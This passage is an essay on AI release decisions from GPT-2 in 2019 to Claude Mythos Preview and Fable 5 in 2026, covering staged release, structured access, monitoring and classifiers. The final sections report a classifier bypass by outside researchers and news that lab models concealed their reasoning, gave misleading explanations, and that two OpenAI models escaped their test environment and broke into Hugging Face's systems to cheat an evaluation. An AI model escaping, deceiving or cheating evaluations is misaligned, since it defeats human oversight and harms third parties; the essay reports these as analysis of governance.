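His model was also poor. In *Addendum* (2019) he reported that it scored 109.47 on LAMBADA, where lower is better, compared with 8.63 for GPT-2. He doubted it was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but had to guess at details OpenAI's paper left out. Withholding the training code therefore slowed him down, though he believed the faults were easy to fix.

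Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues had more success with *OpenGPT-2* (August 2019). Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown with no experience of language modelling. They trained a model the same size as GPT-2 on about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google also provided, and its perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They published the weights. They argued that since two beginners could do this, many others could too, and the delay protected nobody. They also thought that defenders needed such models to detect synthetic text.

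Gokaslan and Cohen's success in copying GPT-2 cut OpenAI's nine-month delay to about six months. It fits OpenAI's original claim, which was only that withholding the weights would limit the number of organisations able to release such a model at first. But it doesn't show that copying GPT-2 from its paper alone was easy, because they adapted the published code of another system, Grover. How long one laboratory can delay a technology depends on what the others publish. Shevlane doubts that a field this scattered can coordinate. At one large conference in 2020, more than 1,000 papers came from nearly 500 organisations.

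Their point about defence is weaker than it looked in August. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector based on RoBERTa, which is not designed to generate text, identified GPT-2's writing better than one based on a GPT-2 model of the same size. A defender needs many samples of the generator's output, which OpenAI had been publishing since May.

### Grover, CTRL and the example OpenAI set

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had designed Grover to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. They published the code and sent the largest version's weights to researchers who asked by email. Several months later they released those weights to everyone.

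Salesforce released its own large model, CTRL, in full from the start. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, had first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he released CTRL, he said that they were dangerous and that people needed access to them to prepare defences. He favoured openness in both cases, which suggests that the dispute was about more than the level of risk.

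Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019) criticised OpenAI's restraint on different grounds in *Pretrained AI Models*. They argued that scientists competing to top a leaderboard cannot be trusted to regulate themselves, and that OpenAI had held back only a file while the research went on. They added that news that something is possible often spurs imitators more than a detailed description does. These are good arguments for outside oversight, but they apply equally to Salesforce's decision to publish CTRL.

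Other companies moved closer to OpenAI's position. Hugging Face kept some of its internal models private, and AI21 Labs noted that its public demo used a model no bigger than those already available. Brundage had hoped to establish a norm, and by November several labs were at least explaining their release decisions publicly, though they disagreed about what to release.

### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

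Both Socher and the team behind Grover borrowed an argument from computer security, that publishing an attack helps people to defend against it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, propose a way to test this field by field. For attackers, they ask two things:

- Would they have obtained the knowledge anyway?
- Are they able to understand and apply it?

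The same questions apply to defenders, along with three more:

- How many extra people will work on a solution because of the publication?
- Does an effective solution exist?
- How hard is it to get everyone to adopt it?

Publishing a software flaw usually does well on this test, because other people would probably have found it anyway and a patch can reach users quickly. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

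Shevlane and Dafoe think that much misuse of AI is more like a flaw in a lock than a flaw in software, because it exploits social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People have good reasons to recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. Detectors are of limited help because attackers can use them too. When Grover's makers ran its articles through their detector and kept only those that passed, the articles they kept were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more to cause misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of AI cases.

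They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish anyway. They think researchers should ask which decision the whole field ought to make. This is sound advice for setting a norm, but a laboratory that is the only one to follow it may lose the benefits of openness without preventing any harm.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication matters most to people skilled enough to use a result but not to produce it themselves. For GPT-2's weights, those were people who could run a large model but not pay to train one, roughly the first two of OpenAI's tiers. So the delay targeted the groups it could affect, but OpenAI's monitoring suggests that those groups were not yet ready to do much with the model. Shevlane and Dafoe consider only effects on security, so a result that helps attackers might still be worth publishing for its scientific value.

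Whittlestone and Ovadya divide such disagreements into those about how great the risks are, how well restrictions work, and what future systems will require. The events of 2019 gave the critics some support on the risks and the restrictions. They did much less to settle what future systems will require, which mattered a great deal to OpenAI's staff. Cameron told Shevlane that if researchers did not start changing their publication norms while it seemed like a joke, they would not be ready when it became important.

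### What OpenAI recommended

Solaiman and colleagues ended with three recommendations. The first was to build frameworks for weighing the harms and benefits of a release, which they had found difficult to do in advance. OpenAI had begun working on this with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and other organisations.

The second was to build the legal and technical means for outsiders to study risks before publication. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and giving them access to several models on the same terms, to avoid a new negotiation each time. They warned that every additional partner makes a leak more likely, and said that private sharing should not disadvantage researchers with little computing power.

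Their third recommendation was that laboratories talk to one another before publishing. In February, OpenAI had not known whether others were about to release something similar, and afterwards it was largely unable to find out how attempts to copy GPT-2 were going. Gokaslan and colleagues, who were making one of those copies, had tried several times without success to ask GPT-2's developers about details of the model.

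## Release decisions after GPT-2, 2020 to December 2026

In September and October 2019, while OpenAI was preparing its last GPT-2 release, a team of social scientists surveyed machine-learning researchers about the kind of publication norm Brundage wanted (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They wrote to 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 answered at least part of the survey.

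About 59% of respondents agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a serious discussion of the ethical implications before publishing. Only 22% thought researchers must always share the trained model, while 84% thought they must always share a high-level description of their methods. So when OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, it departed from common practice but not from a rule that most researchers insisted on. Still, respondents generally wanted to encourage model sharing, and their support for pre-publication review does not mean they supported withholding research.

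Conferences made some progress on review. In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to submit statements about the impact of their work and rejected four papers on ethical grounds. The companies that built the largest language models took a different approach that depended much less on agreement among researchers.

### GPT-3 and structured access

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, in May 2020. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and took more than 100 times as much computing to train. OpenAI kept the weights instead of releasing them in stages, and in June it opened a paid service, its first commercial product. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's continuation. Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access because people can use the model without holding a copy.

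As he describes the early service, OpenAI had several means of control:

- Developers had to get OpenAI's approval before launching a product. Staff checked the plan against a set of rules and could ask for changes, such as making users log in.
- Software scanned the text going into and out of the model. OpenAI built one program to recognise political text, for example, so that it could look for election propaganda.
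- OpenAI could shut off a customer who broke the rules, and it could change the rules as it learned more.
- OpenAI capped each customer's use and by default showed only the model's five likeliest next tokens, which made it harder to train a copy on the model's answers.

In 2019 OpenAI could only release or withhold a whole model, along with all its good and bad uses. With the paid service it could allow a writing assistant and forbid a program that posted to social media. Academics could also study GPT-3 without receiving its weights, which eased the conflict over research access that had arisen with GPT-2.

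The controls worked best when the misuse was evident from the text itself. In April 2021 OpenAI's monitoring found that some players of AI Dungeon, an adventure game built on GPT-3, were using it to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked the game's makers to add a filter, which players said also blocked harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". This was not one of the four misuses OpenAI had named in 2019, which supports Clark's doubt that developers could name the right dangers in advance.

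Liam Porr, a Berkeley undergraduate, exposed a different weakness in the summer of 2020. He had no GPT-3 account, so a doctoral student ran his prompts for him. For about two weeks he posted roughly one GPT-3 self-help article a day without saying that a machine had written it, and one reached the top of the forum Hacker News. OpenAI did not intervene, and Porr stopped by choice. The articles looked harmless, and OpenAI couldn't tell from the text that he was hiding how they were written.

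Structured access also depends on others being unable to copy the model easily. Other groups had overtaken the GPT-2 release within months, but in February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, Shevlane knew of no freely available equivalent to GPT-3. The closest attempt he describes came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that included Connor Leahy, who had decided against releasing his copy of GPT-2. EleutherAI's largest model had 20 billion parameters. Leahy told Shevlane that a GPT-2 model generally fitted on a single graphics processor, whereas GPT-3 had to be split across many machines, which took a team of engineers. The cost and difficulty of training therefore delayed copies of GPT-3 for longer than any appeal to other laboratories had delayed copies of GPT-2. Leahy now wanted to publish because he thought safety researchers needed to examine such models closely.

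### Safety and business

Shevlane's interviews suggest the service had mixed origins. Cameron, the senior OpenAI staff member who had described the GPT-2 decision to him, said it began in early 2020 as a tool for OpenAI's own researchers, and people then realised it might work as a product. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and Cameron mentioned "a slight incentive to try and make some money". Another employee, whom Shevlane calls Robin, saw the service as "unfinished business from GPT-2". Shevlane accepts that it may have been mainly a business plan, with protection against misuse as a bonus.

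An outsider cannot easily separate these motives, because a company that keeps its weights can both block spammers and charge other users. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it gave up some scientific credit and goodwill and had no product to protect. After 2020, companies also kept their weights to make money from them, so withholding was much weaker evidence of how dangerous a company thought its model was. Structured access has safety benefits, but it also makes it easier for companies to cite misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy, as Brundage and colleagues had feared in 2018.

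Selling access also undid OpenAI's attempt to avoid drawing attention to GPT-3. Clark had favoured announcing GPT-2's dangers frankly, but OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for months, wrote no blog post for it and, by Cameron's account, deliberately made the paper dull. In July 2020, early users of the service posted examples of GPT-3 writing computer code, and it became one of the most hyped AI systems up to that time.

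### The argument over GPT-2's history

Clark and Askell now work at Anthropic, a rival laboratory founded by former OpenAI staff. Brundage left OpenAI and founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI developers.

In a June 2024 essay, Clark still thought that forecast harms would arrive if the forecasters understood the technology. But he believed, as Willison quotes him, that people had a poor record of judging the timing, scale and severity of such harms. He called this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy. He also warned that governments rarely give back powers. He stood by one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically. Willison added that anyone could by then train a GPT-2-class model for about $20, compared with the Brown students' $50,000 in 2019.

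In March 2025, OpenAI gave a less flattering account of its GPT-2 decision in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It said it had once believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of human abilities, would arrive in one sudden step. Under that view, developers could prepare only by practising on existing systems, treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI gave GPT-2 as its example. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, with AGI as one point in that series. Fortune (2025) took this as close to an admission that some of the critics of 2019 had been right.

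Brundage publicly accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. He argued that the GPT-2 release was an early case of the approach OpenAI now recommended, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He denied that the release was based on a belief in a sudden leap. He granted that the model would probably have been safe to release at once, but said that people did not know that in 2019. He also objected to a standard of proof under which a company keeps releasing models until somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

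In the 2019 interview, Brundage pointed to growing evidence of gradual change, which supports his account of what he believed at the time. OpenAI's version also has some support, because Cameron described "discontinuous jumps in capability" to Shevlane as moments when the future arrives early. The staff evidently held more than one view. Brundage's claim that the release was incremental is weaker, because OpenAI had not announced a plan for later stages in February 2019.

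In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the newsletter writer thezvi worried more about the lesson people would draw from the decision to withhold GPT-2. If they concluded only that OpenAI had looked silly, without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake, they would be badly prepared for a real danger. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that is little help in deciding how a developer should act when it cannot yet tell whether a model is dangerous.

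### Testing for the worst case: gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models (models whose weights anyone can download) since GPT-2. Because it could not recall the models after release, OpenAI tried to find out beforehand how dangerous a hostile user could make them. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and computer hacking, and judged that even this version did not reach the level OpenAI classed as high risk.

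In 2019 Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writings, but OpenAI had no threshold for judging the result. It had one for gpt-oss, and the test result could in principle have stopped the release. However, OpenAI set the threshold, ran the test and interpreted the result itself. Such a test also covers only the methods its designers think of, and other people can keep altering a published model for years.

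### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage.

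The evidence of danger was much more specific than anything OpenAI had in February 2019. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes giving the model a program and its source code, without internet access, and asking it to find a security flaw. The model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers had not known about. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search that found it took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

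Carlini and colleagues also measured how often the model could write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. This gave researchers a way to measure OpenAI's claim that a model would make an old crime cheaper. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two working exploits for Firefox in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, including the sandbox that confines a compromised page, so the result does not mean the model found 181 ways to take over an ordinary user's computer. But Anthropic engineers with no security training had also asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a complete one the next morning.

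Outsiders could check part of this. The makers of OpenBSD, the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg had repaired flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. More than 99% of the flaws remained unrepaired, however, so Anthropic could not describe them safely. For some, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. Readers have to trust Anthropic about the document's contents until it is published, when anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed.

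thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasted OpenAI's general precaution in 2019, which he still thought reasonable for its time, with Anthropic's fear of concrete attacks. Willison, a software developer who was not among the trusted partners, found the risks credible and thought the delay a reasonable price for giving defenders more time.

Responsible disclosure was a very poor comparison for GPT-2, but it fits Mythos Preview quite well because software makers can write patches during the delay. A patch can still help attackers who compare the old code with the new before users have installed it. In later tests on 18 Firefox patches, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits on its own. The model's general hacking skill can't be patched either. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to hack, and the skill came with better coding and reasoning, much as GPT-2's ability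 to summarise came with better prediction of text.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had no written rule that settled whether to withhold its model. It had a detailed Responsible Scaling Policy for judging dangerous models, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. Seven years after GPT-2, a leading laboratory still made its most prominent decision to withhold a model case by case, as Askell had recommended.

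### What Anthropic released later

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. The general public got Claude Fable 5, while only vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed. Separate programs called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5. When they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model through its answers, a weaker model replies instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the classifiers also caught harmless requests.

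| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger named | fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing | attacks on software |
| Evidence at the announcement | fluent samples, with no known attempt at misuse | thousands of unknown flaws, and working exploits |
| What defenders could do in the delay | study detection, warn the public | repair the flaws |
| Time to wider release | almost nine months | nine weeks, for a newer model with safeguards |
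| Form of wider release | weights to download | a service that Anthropic can monitor and shut off |

Anthropic withheld a model in April and sold a similar one in June, which opened it to the charge OpenAI had faced in 2019, of exaggerating a model's danger. The *Fortune* article *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) included a reminder, in a photo caption, that Anthropic had first deemed the model "too dangerous to release". The charge is weaker against Anthropic because in April it had named better safeguards as the condition for offering such models widely, and in June it still kept the less guarded version from the public. However, Anthropic decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough.

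Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to show how to exploit a flaw. In response, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that weaker public models could find the same flaws and that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Fable 5. It still trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

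OpenAI could never have recalled GPT-2 in this way. The power to shut off a model also let a government take a product from all its users over what may have been a minor fault. By October, Anthropic had moved to a more regular system in which security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. Solaiman and colleagues had proposed similar vetting for researchers in 2019.

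### Doubts inside the laboratories

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. According to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026), Axios cited more than two dozen sources. They described unreleased models that were far stronger than the public ones and hard or impossible to control in tests. They said some of the models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models.

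Readers cannot check most of these accounts, but OpenAI had already admitted to one serious case. Two of its models had escaped from the environment where staff were testing them and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

Withholding a model's weights, as OpenAI did in 2019, guards against misuse by outsiders. It helps much less if the model itself may act against its developer's wishes, because the developer's staff still run it on the company's computers. Anthropic had begun to treat internal use as a kind of release. In February 2026, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review to check that a model would not damage the company's systems before letting staff use it widely. The model, an early version of Mythos Preview, passed, but Anthropic later reported that using it internally had revealed problems in the company's safety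 processes.
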